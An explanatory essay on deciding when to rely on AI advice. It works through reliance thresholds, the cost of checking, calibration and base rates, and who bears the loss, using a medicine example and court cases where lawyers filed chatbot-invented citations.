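# When to Rely on AI Advice if Mistakes Cost Some People More than Others

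## What does relying on advice mean, and who can pay when it is wrong?

An adviser is a person or system that recommends an answer or action while someone else makes the decision. Doctors, accountants and relatives have long filled this role. So now do chatbots, which are programs built on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May and found that 29% use AI tools for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, by Kemp for the polling company Gallup, reports that one in five US adults who looked for financial guidance in the past year used AI. Since about three-quarters of adults looked for guidance, that is roughly 15% of all US adults.

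Every adviser is sometimes wrong. Whether it makes sense to act on AI advice depends on how often it is right, how much worse it is to follow a wrong answer than to miss a right one, and who is harmed by the mistakes. People easily confuse these questions, and a few terms help to distinguish them.

### Acting on advice and trusting the adviser

Relying on advice means acting on it, whatever one feels about its source. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will be right or will act well. (Philosophers often define trust more strictly, for instance by requiring that one can hold the adviser to account.) *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who relies on her bank adviser without trusting him, because she concludes that following his recommendation is still the best thing to do. Someone else may trust an adviser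 in general but decide that a particular recommendation is a mistake. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) states that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

Surveys show traces of both patterns. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports on a poll of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 14% had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of what the AI told them, while only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. So at least 10% of recent users skipped a visit because of information they did not strongly trust. But a third of recent users trusted the information at least to some degree, and the people who skipped visits may mostly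 belong to that third, which weakens this as evidence of reliance without trust.

The opposite pattern, trust without reliance, is easier to see with money. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults have at least some confidence in human financial advisers, yet only about a third of the people who sought guidance went to one. Cost seems to be part of the reason, especially for young adults.

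A poll about trust is poor evidence of whether people use advice well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental studies and likewise concludes that learning about reliance requires observing what people do with right and wrong advice, case by case.

### A medicine, a doctor and a chatbot

Suppose a doctor prescribes a woman a medicine and tells her to keep taking it. The medicine makes her tired, so she asks a chatbot whether she can safely stop, and the chatbot recommends stopping.

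naTemat's *17 mln Polaków pyta AI o zdrowie* describes a survey of 1,000 Polish adults by the marketing agency On Board Think Kong and the pollster SW Research. Of the respondents who had consulted AI about their health in the past year, 8.3% had changed the dose of a medicine or stopped taking it without consulting a doctor. This percentage is rough because it represents only about 48 people and the survey involved a marketing agency rather than a health institute, but it suggests that the behaviour occurs outside thought experiments.

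Without the chatbot, the woman would follow her doctor's current instructions and keep taking the pills. This is her fallback, the baseline for measuring what she gains or loses by following advice. Let B be the gain from following right advice and L the loss from following wrong advice. If she can stop safely, stopping spares her the tiredness and the cost of the pills; call that gain B = 100. If she cannot, her illness may return, perhaps badly enough to put her in hospital; call that loss L = 900. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and only the nine-to-one ratio of L to B matters for deciding what to do.

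A different fallback changes both numbers, even when the question and answer stay the same. In an earlier poll, from March, KFF (2026) found that 19% of people who had used AI for health information said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Someone in that position may have no current instructions to fall back on and be left to guess or wait. A chatbot has to be much better to improve on a competent doctor than to improve on guesswork.

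### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

When the advice departs from the fallback, as it does here, there are four possible outcomes.

| | She follows the advice and stops | She rejects the advice and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | She gains 100 | Under-reliance: nothing changes, and she misses a gain of 100 |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: she loses 900 | Nothing changes, and she avoids a loss of 900 |

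Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe a single decision, judged against the facts, rather than a person's temperament, so the same person can do both at different times.

Schemmer and colleagues measured the four outcomes with the judge–advisor system, a method in which a participant decides, receives advice and then decides again. Two hundred people each judged whether sixteen hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with a bonus of 12 cents for every right answer. The AI model behind the advice was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough cases of both right and wrong advice. One group saw the advice without any explanation. When these participants had started out wrong and the advice was right, they switched to it in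 29.59% of cases. When they had started out right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer in 71.87% of cases.

Participants switched to right advice in about 30% of cases and to wrong advice in about 28%, which looks like a general reluctance to change one's mind, with almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.87% of cases in which participants held out against wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it, but that is hard to accept when they resisted right advice almost as often. Their accuracy went from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it, a change too small to mean much. A second group saw the same kind of advice with highlights on the words that had weighed most in the AI's classification. That group switched to right advice in 38.87% of cases and to wrong advice in 30.55%, a larger gap of about 8 percentage points.

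These figures exclude cases in which the user's first view matches the advice. Suppose the chatbot had recommended carrying on with the medicine, and the woman had carried on. In a log of the conversation this looks like obedience, but she would have done the same without asking, so her choice doesn't show whether she relied on the chatbot or on her doctor. With two possible answers, there are eight sequences of first view, advice and final decision. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first view and the advice match. Raees and Papangelis object on the same grounds to studies that measure reliance by how often users end up agreeing with the AI, since a high rate of agreement may come from persuasion or from both parties tending to be right. Agreement can still have an effect. It might make the woman surer of herself or stop her from ringing the pharmacist, but you couldn't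 tell that from her final decision alone.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out a weakness in the scheme, which is that in many real decisions nobody forms an independent view before the AI's recommendation arrives. Asking people for a first answer may also make them reluctant to change it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step design, so much of the evidence on over-reliance and under-reliance comes from a situation that is probably rare when people ask a chatbot a question. One reason for choosing the medicine case is that the doctor's instructions stand in for the missing first view.

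### How sure, and how often right

The woman cannot know which row of the table she is in before she chooses. At best she can have a probability, which is useful only if it is related to the facts. Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a chatbot gives a hundred answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and about ninety are right, its stated confidence is well calibrated. If only sixty are right, it is overconfident.

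A person's certainty can be well or badly calibrated in the same way. KFF's poll in May found that 56% of US adults are confident they can tell whether health information from a chatbot is true or false. The share was 69% among people who use AI for health at least monthly, against 51% among those who use it occasionally or never. The poll does not show whether regular users are more confident because practice has made them better at this or because habit has made them complacent, since KFF asked people how confident they were and did not test their ability.

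A well-calibrated chatbot can still often be wrong. If it states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the woman should not stop her medicine on its advice because she has 900 to lose and only 100 to gain.

### Two kinds of error, two different prices

In the hotel experiment, every right answer earned 12 cents, so a participant lost the same amount by following wrong advice as by rejecting right advice. Plain accuracy also weights the two errors equally. For the woman, however, following one wrong recommendation to stop cancels the benefit of following nine right ones. This imbalance determines her reliance threshold, which is how likely the advice must be to be right before following it is better than the fallback.

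The inequality applies to a particular recommendation, not to a whole field such as medicine or money. The same woman might have chest pain and plan to sleep it off, and the chatbot might recommend going to hospital at once. She loses an evening if she follows the advice and it is wrong, but she may die if she ignores it and it is right. B is much larger than L, so it makes sense to follow even rather doubtful advice. People receive both sorts of recommendation in practice. In the Polish survey that naTemat describes, 13.6% of those who used AI for health matters booked a doctor's appointment that they probably would not have made otherwise, while 7.4% cancelled a planned one. A single accuracy figure for "health questions" would lump these together, although wrong advice to see a doctor usually wastes an appointment, while wrong advice not to see one can lead to a missed diagnosis.

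### Who bears the loss

So far the woman has borne the whole loss of 900, but others may bear some of it. If the medicine prevents seizures and she drives to work, part of the loss may fall on a stranger on the road, a third party who never used the chatbot. The provider, the company that makes the AI system, may lose a subscriber or some of its reputation. If a pharmacy chain has put the chatbot into its own app, the chain is the deployer, the organisation that makes the system available to users, and angry customers will probably complain to it first. If the woman's doctor consults the system and passes the answer on, the doctor is a professional intermediary, who risks her standing and perhaps her licence while the patient risks her health. Liability law can later shift some of the loss among these parties, but only the part that money can compensate for.

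Whether some people bear more of the loss than others is a separate question from whether some kinds of error cause more loss than others. If an insurer pays the woman's hospital bill, the total loss L is still 900, but she bears less of it. Following a bad restaurant recommendation may be about as harmful as missing a good one, but the diner bears all of the loss.

Some evidence suggests that users bear losses from AI advice. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey comes from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with a commercial interest in doubts about chatbots, and respondents judged for themselves what caused their losses. The figure also covers only over-reliance, leaving out what people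 lost by ignoring good advice and what others gained by following it.

Some users also stand to lose more than others. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, describes a simulation by the economist Tim de Silva and colleagues at Stanford and MIT. They asked 1,000 people to write the questions they would ask an AI system about their finances, gave these to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers for life. People with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation, and the advice they received left their simulated counterparts nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60 than those of other AI users. This gap doesn't show whether they would have done better without AI. De Silva thinks the advice is better than the way many people make such decisions, so people with low financial literacy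 could end up poorer than other users but still better off than if they had decided on their own.

The models also often recommended particular companies' funds without being asked. De Silva considers those recommendations reasonable but notes that providers may have an incentive to steer people towards certain products. A provider that acted on this incentive could profit from a recommendation that loses the user money.

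## How likely to be right must advice be before it is worth following?

Suppose the woman thinks that the chatbot's recommendation to stop her medicine has a probability p of being right. If she follows it, she gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. On average, following is worth

pB − (1 − p)L.

Rejecting the advice leaves her with the fallback, which is worth zero. So she should follow it when pB is larger than (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives

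p > L/(L + B),

and the right-hand side is the reliance threshold. With B = 100 and L = 900, it is 900/1,000, or 0.9. If wrong advice cost her only 100, it would be 0.5, and she could follow anything more likely right than wrong. For the chest pain, suppose that a needless trip to hospital costs her 10 and a necessary one is worth 990. The threshold is then 0.01, and she should go even if the chatbot is probably mistaken.

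The formula comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing H with L gives L/(L + B).

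Computer scientists use the same rule for programs that sort cases into classes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. For a $1,000 payment, approving instead of refusing gains $40 if the payment is genuine and loses $1,020 if it is not. The threshold is 1,020/1,060, or about 96%, so the bank should refuse the payment if it is only 90% likely to be genuine.

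### Getting B and L right

Most mistakes with the formula come from getting the two amounts wrong. Elkan warns that people can easily measure different missed opportunities against different baselines. The woman would do this if she counted the 100 both as a gain from following right advice and as a loss from rejecting it. This double counting would lower her threshold from 0.9 to 900/1,100, about 0.82, even though nothing about the medicine had changed.

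Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a different kind of double counting, in which the chance of a bad outcome enters both the probability that the advice is wrong and the loss if it is. Suppose that stopping is unsafe for the woman but would bring the illness back only half the time, with a loss of 1,800 when it does. Her average loss from wrong advice is then 900, so L is 900. If she also lowered her estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong because the illness might not return, she would count that possibility twice.

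B and L also depend on what a person cares about. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If tiredness is ruining the woman's working life, B might be 300 and her threshold 0.75. Someone else with the same illness, pills and chatbot could reasonably reject the advice she follows.

According to the 2025 paper *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, a community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer can still turn to her training, supervisors and peers, so she is no worse off than she would have been without the chatbot. Following a wrong answer is more dangerous, because a patient could receive the wrong dose. This is a good argument for a high threshold where existing care is good, but where care is poor, correct advice might save a life that the fallback would lose, and B may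 be as large as L.

The threshold is lower when the fallback takes effort. Suppose someone can fill in a tax form himself or copy the chatbot's answer, and B and L are both 100 before counting effort. If filling in the form himself takes effort worth 20, copying saves him that effort whether the answer is right or wrong. This raises B to 120 and lowers L to 80, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to 80/200, or 0.4. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives the same effect by comparing the AI's chance of being right with the person's own. Following an AI that is less accurate than oneself can be rational if the gap in accuracy is smaller than the effort saved divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. In this example, the gap must be smaller than 20/200, or 10 percentage points.

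### Checking first

The woman could also ring a pharmacist before deciding. Let k be the burden of checking, including her time and any delay, and suppose for now that the pharmacist is always right. She then stops the medicine only if the advice is right, so the plan is worth pB − k on average. Checking beats following the advice unchecked when k is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss it prevents. It beats the fallback when k is less than pB, the gain she can expect from the advice.

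With p = 0.95 and k = 20, the two values of L lead to different choices.

| | L = 900 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow without checking** | 95 − 45 = 50 | 95 − 5 = 90 |
| **Check, and follow if confirmed** | 95 − 20 = 75 | 95 − 20 = 75 |
| **Keep to the fallback** | 0 | 0 |

When L is 900, the probability that the advice is right exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so following it without checking is better than ignoring it, but calling the pharmacist is better still. When L is 100, the call isn't worth making, so her best choice each time is to follow the advice without checking, even though it will be wrong about one time in twenty.

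Checking is the best choice when p lies between k/B and 1 − k/L. That range is 0.2 to about 0.98 when L is 900, and 0.2 to 0.8 when L is 100. Pauker and Kassirer derived two such limits for medical tests: a doctor should withhold treatment below the lower limit, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. When k is small, checking therefore makes even quite unreliable advice useful. When L is 900, advice that is 70% likely to be right is worth 50 to the woman if she checks it, as much as unchecked advice that is 95% likely to be right.

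How easily people can check an AI's answer depends on the task. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a maze. If an AI only states that a route to the exit exists, the user has to solve the maze to check, but if it draws the route, she can trace it in seconds. They collected 29 experimental results on AI explanations, and in only five did the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without the explanation worked as well. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, so their classification may exaggerate the difference, but the result fits the arithmetic. An explanation that lowers k is valuable, while one that only describes how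 the system reached its answer may not help people find its mistakes.

### When the check can be wrong

Real pharmacists make mistakes, so suppose this one judges the chatbot's advice correctly 90% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 cases with p = 0.95, she confirms 855 of the 950 right recommendations and 5 of the 50 wrong ones. With L at 900, checking is worth 85.5 − 4.5 − 20 = 61, which is less than with a perfect check but more than the 50 from following the advice without checking.

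As L rises with B, p and k fixed, the best choice changes twice. Below a loss of about 656, the woman should follow the advice without ringing. Between 656 and 13,100, she should ring. Above 13,100, she should carry on with the medicine without ringing, because even if the pharmacist confirmed the advice, the remaining risk would be too great for the call to be worthwhile. If the pharmacist were never wrong, ringing would remain worthwhile however large the loss.

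*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this result for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks themselves. In its example, an agent has 72% confidence in a shipping address it stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably post routine documents there, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and decline to send it if it can't. The paper relies on an older principle from decision theory, that information has value only if it could change what one does. If the woman would stop the medicine whatever the pharmacist told her, the call has no value, even if it reassures her.

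The pharmacist in this example answers only yes or no. A real pharmacist might say "probably fine" or "certainly fine", and the woman could decide which is enough. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a graded medical test as simply positive or negative, with fixed error rates, leads doctors to test too little, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. By the same reasoning, a check that seems useless when the answer is only yes or no may be worth making if the woman acts only on a very firm answer.

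The 90% figure also holds only if the pharmacist catches the chatbot's mistakes as reliably as anyone else's. Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" might take almost no effort, but the second answer adds little if the chatbot repeats its mistake.

As advice improves, checking it becomes less worthwhile, because the expected loss from errors, (1 − p)L, shrinks. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. They find that a tiny change in the worker's ability to spot errors can switch her best choice from one of these to another. A rational person may therefore stop checking once a system becomes slightly better. Her employer may still want her to check, since the employer may bear more of the loss than she does.

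### The chance that this piece of advice is right

The p in the formula is the probability that a particular recommendation is right, which may be far from the adviser's average accuracy. Medical tests are the standard example. Suppose 10,000 people, 2% of whom have a condition, take a test that detects 95% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity).

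| | Has the condition | Doesn't have it | Share of these results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive result** | 190 | 490 | about 28% |
| **Negative result** | 10 | 9,310 | about 99.9% |

The test is right for 95% of the people who take it, but a positive result is right only about 28% of the time. So few people have the condition that healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people who do. An adviser that recommended treatment after every positive result could truthfully claim 95% accuracy, but the probability that its recommendations to treat were right would be well short of even a 0.5 threshold.

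The chance that a positive result is right also depends on who takes the test. Elkan proves a rule for converting a probability that is correct in one population into one that is correct in another, provided that the sick people in both populations are alike and so are the healthy people. If 20% of the people taking the test have the condition, perhaps because they all have symptoms, a positive result is right about 83% of the time. A figure from a developer's trial may therefore mislead a user whose circumstances differ from those of the trial's participants.

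Advice that contradicts a good fallback needs the same care. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts what the person would have done, so the relevant p is the chance that the adviser is right when the two disagree. Suppose the chatbot is right about such medicines 95% of the time and the woman's doctor 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, only the chatbot will be right in 95, and only the doctor in 45. When they disagree, the chatbot is therefore right in 95 cases out of 140, or about 68%. That is far below the threshold of 0.9, even though the chatbot is the better adviser overall, but it is well within the range where calling the pharmacist is worthwhile.

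If the two tend to go wrong in the same cases, the chatbot's chance of being right when they disagree is higher than 68%, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. People seem to be bad at accounting for this. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) cites research in which radiologists failed to allow for possible overlap between an AI's assessment and their own.

Lagziel and Tsodikovich also work out when a person should combine her own view with the AI's. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" 60% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time. By their formula, someone who cares only about being right should always follow the AI if her own accuracy is below about 73%, and ignore it if her accuracy is above about 86%. In between, she should give the more common answer, "no", whenever she and the AI disagree. If she is also right 80% of the time,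 this rule raises her accuracy to about 83%, a modest gain over what she or the AI could achieve alone.

The woman may also have left something relevant out of her question, such as an earlier attempt to stop that ended badly. If so, her p should be lower than that of someone who gave the chatbot the full history. Weighing a contradictory answer also takes time. Wolczynski and colleagues count that time against the advice and conclude that an AI adviser should sometimes withhold it.

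### Not knowing p

The woman has to estimate p, and how she could do so from tests of the system is a question for later. Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.85. For a single decision she can use the average, 0.92, which is just above her threshold, and following the advice is worth 20. Being unsure about p is not by itself a reason for extra caution, because the average already accounts for that uncertainty.

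Learning which figure is correct would be valuable because it could change her decision. She would follow the advice at 0.99, for a gain of 90, and reject it at 0.85, for no gain. Her average gain would be 45 instead of 20, so she should be willing to pay up to 25 to find out. If the two candidates were 0.91 and 0.93, their average would be the same, but she would follow the advice either way, so learning the answer would be worth nothing.

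Uncertainty about p matters much more when the possible loss is very large. With B = 100 and L = 1,000,000, the threshold is about 0.9999. At p = 0.999 the woman would lose about 900 on average by following the advice, yet hardly anyone could tell 0.999 from 0.9999 in practice. For stakes like these, the formula mostly shows that her estimate of p isn't good enough to act on.

It may then be easier to reduce L than to raise p. If her doctor could lower the dose gradually and restore it at the first bad sign, the loss from wrong advice might be 150 instead of 900, and her threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. An irreversible step removes that option, so the loss from taking it should include whatever she could have gained by waiting and learning more.

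Wang and colleagues' system also refuses to act if the probability of a serious loss exceeds a fixed limit, even when the average outcome looks favourable. Someone who had valued a catastrophe correctly would not need this limit, because L would already reflect how bad it is. The limit helps when the estimates may be wrong, which is nearly always. But it has to cover the fallback as well as the advice. In the chest-pain case the catastrophe comes from staying at home, so a rule that forbade risky actions but treated the fallback as safe would do harm.

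### Why "follow it only when it is right" is not a rule

Much research on AI advice uses a simpler standard. Raees and Papangelis quote a common definition of appropriate reliance as people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". By this standard, the woman should stop the medicine if stopping is safe and carry on if it isn't, but she needs the chatbot because she doesn't know whether stopping is safe.

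Fok and Weld separate two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether following it had the better expected outcome at the time. With L at 100 and p at 0.95, the woman should follow the advice without checking. In the one case in twenty where the advice is wrong, she over-relies by the outcome-graded measure, but she has made no error of judgement. Counts of over-reliance and under-reliance are useful for adding up harm, but they don't show whether anyone should have chosen differently.

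Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that judging by outcomes can even lead to the wrong conclusion about whether someone relies on AI too much or too little. Suppose a user disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the AI gets 80 right, and she follows it on 90 of them, chosen more or less at random. On average she ends up right on 74 questions. She would have been right on 80 if she had followed the AI every time, so she should rely on it more. Her errors suggest the opposite, because on average she accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects only 8 right ones.

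In their framework, a person can lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To separate the two losses, they compare three scores: what the person achieved, what an ideal decision-maker with the same information would achieve, and what that decision-maker would achieve if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

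Suppose that 100 disagreements fall into two groups of 50 that an attentive user could tell apart. The AI is right in 90% of the cases in the strong group and 20% in the weak group, and the user is right in the rest. An ideal user follows the AI in every strong case and no weak ones, and gets 85 right. A real user follows it in 40 strong cases and 20 weak ones, and gets 65 right. An ideal user who had to follow it 60 times would do so in all 50 strong cases and 10 weak ones, and get 79 right. The real user loses 6 right answers by following the AI too often and 14 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust it less could recover at most the 6.

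Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three published experiments. In one, participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

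In another experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal user would have gained little by adding their own judgement. Still, participants who saw the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer. The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to following it as often as they should, but were slightly worse at choosing which cases to follow it in.

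Guo and colleagues' main calculation tends to exaggerate discrimination loss because it treats the observed cases as if they were all the cases there are, which gives the ideal user more knowledge than anyone could have had. They reached the same conclusions with a more conservative calculation. Their framework also requires a record of what people would have decided without the AI, and it covers only choices between that answer and the AI's. Within those limits, it can handle any payoffs, including a loss of 900 against a gain of 100.

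A more recent experiment shows that a display can change how often people follow advice without helping them decide when to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a photograph of the car with its technical details. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. They followed the AI more than the others did when the two conclusions agreed, whether the AI was right or wrong, but seeing the conclusions conflict made no difference.

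The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed, so agreement didn't help participants decide when to follow the AI. Agreement is often informative outside the laboratory, and treating it as a good sign may be a sensible habit that this experiment was designed to make unhelpful. But participants had no evidence that the habit worked here, and the extra detail made the AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to find.

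## What changes when someone else pays for the mistake?

The woman with the medicine takes the whole gain and the whole loss, but professionals who consult AI for clients or patients usually don't. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for past court decisions that support her argument. Her fallback is to search a legal database herself. If she copies the answer into her brief and it is right, she saves time worth B = 100 and keeps all of that gain because she charges a fixed fee. If it is wrong, the damage is L = 900, but she bears only a fifth of it, 180. Her client, the other side and the court bear the rest.

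The lawyer's private threshold, which counts only her own gains and losses, is 180/(180 + 100), or about 0.64. The total threshold, which counts everyone's, is still 0.9. If the chatbot's answer is right with probability 0.8, she expects to gain 80 − 36 = 44 by using it. The others expect to lose 0.2 × 720 = 144, so the expected total loss is 100. Telling her more about the chatbot's accuracy would not help them, because she already knows the correct probability and still expects to gain.

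An employee may face the opposite problem. Suppose an accountant receives only a fifth of B and her firm keeps the rest, but her manager will blame her for all of L. Her private threshold is 900/(900 + 20), or about 0.98. Following advice that is 95% likely to be right would gain everyone together 50 on average, but she would lose 26 on average (19 − 45), so she ignores it.

Someone who receives a share g of the gain and bears a share h of the loss has a private threshold of hL/(hL + gB). If the two shares are equal, they cancel out, so a partner who takes a fifth of both the gain and the loss has the same threshold as the whole firm, even though she has much less at stake.

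However, equal shares don't give her the right incentive to check, because she may bear the whole burden of checking. The lawyer has the same problem. Suppose the burden to her of looking up a decision is k = 20, and looking it up always reveals whether the chatbot was right. If p = 0.95, the best choice for her differs from the best choice for everyone.

| | Lawyer alone | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
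| **Cite without checking** | 95 − 9 = 86 | 95 − 45 = 50 |
| **Look it up, and cite if confirmed** | 95 − 20 = 75 | 95 − 20 = 75 |
| **Keep to the fallback** | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.8 she would look the decision up, because 60 is better than 44. She stops checking once p passes about 0.89, but checking is still worthwhile for everyone together until p reaches about 0.98. So when a good check is available, her interests conflict with other people's mainly when the advice is fairly reliable.

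### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, including names, dates and quotations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked over 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models did not exist or carried the name of a different case. The figure fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

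If 6.57% of citations are invented, a single citation has about a 93% chance of being real, high enough that the lawyer gains by not checking it. But if a brief has 20 citations and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is invented is about 74%. These rates also leave out citations to real court decisions that don't support the argument.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material, had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 there on 12 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports 2,203 cases from a public tracker, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of these, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. None of these counts includes invented material that nobody noticed, or shows what share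 of AI-assisted filings go wrong.

Vaquill counts 587 American entries that involve a lawyer. Only 158 of those record a sum of money above $1, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Some of these sums are awards of legal fees rather than fines. Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction, which can cost a lawyer far more than $3,000 if it keeps them from working.

A penalty also affects the lawyer's decision only in proportion to her chance of receiving it. If courts catch one invented citation in five, a penalty of 4,500 is needed to give her an expected loss of 900 per invented citation. Part of the penalty also depends on how she responds after the mistake. Vaquill cites *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. Leniency of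 this kind gives lawyers a good reason to admit a mistake, but less reason to check for one beforehand.

The total loss is harder to estimate. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary look-up and tries ratios of 1, 5 and 10. Individual cases at least show who bears the loss.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He kept filing false citations after the court challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost because of its lawyer's work, without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay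 $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

In an Ohio case, the courts penalized the lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who cited four nonexistent decisions. A federal court fined her $7,500 and declined to hold her client in contempt. The state's supreme court later suspended her indefinitely, partly for misconduct unrelated to AI. By the time of her disciplinary hearing, she had paid none of the penalties that courts had imposed on her. Unpaid penalties do not compensate anyone, although the suspension clearly hurt her.

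A client can try to recover the loss by suing for malpractice. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains that the client has to prove a breach of duty, causation and damages, such as a lost claim or extra legal costs. The client bears the loss in the meantime, and permanently if the claim fails or the lawyer has no money.

Sometimes the people harmed by a mistake never chose the person who used the AI. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order containing an invented decision and fictitious witnesses after a law clerk used an AI tool. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction in October and sent the case to another judge. The plaintiffs, who had no part in drafting the order, lost their injunction, although the appeals court also objected to the judge's treatment of the law.

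Even when a court catches every mistake, someone has to do the checking. Liu and colleagues point out that if the filer doesn't, the work falls to opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges. Some lawyers have told courts they had no time to check. In effect, they saved k by passing it on to people who gained nothing from the chatbot.

Unequal costs don't explain all of this. People who represent themselves have their own cases to lose, yet they account for 885 of the American entries in Vaquill's count. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that they also account for 83% of the Canadian decisions examined by the legal-information company Lexum. These shares may partly reflect how many of them use AI. But Liu and colleagues note that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases, so they may be unable to afford k or may overestimate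 p, even when they have more to lose.

People who use AI to prepare court filings also impose losses on others. The chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court said their filings had become better written but contained more made-up references, which courts must check one by one. About 77% of the Canadian cases that Lexum examined ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. An American insurer claims it spent $300,000 on legal fees after someone reopened a settled dispute on ChatGPT's advice, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary website. The insurer has not yet proved this.

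### Patients and other clients

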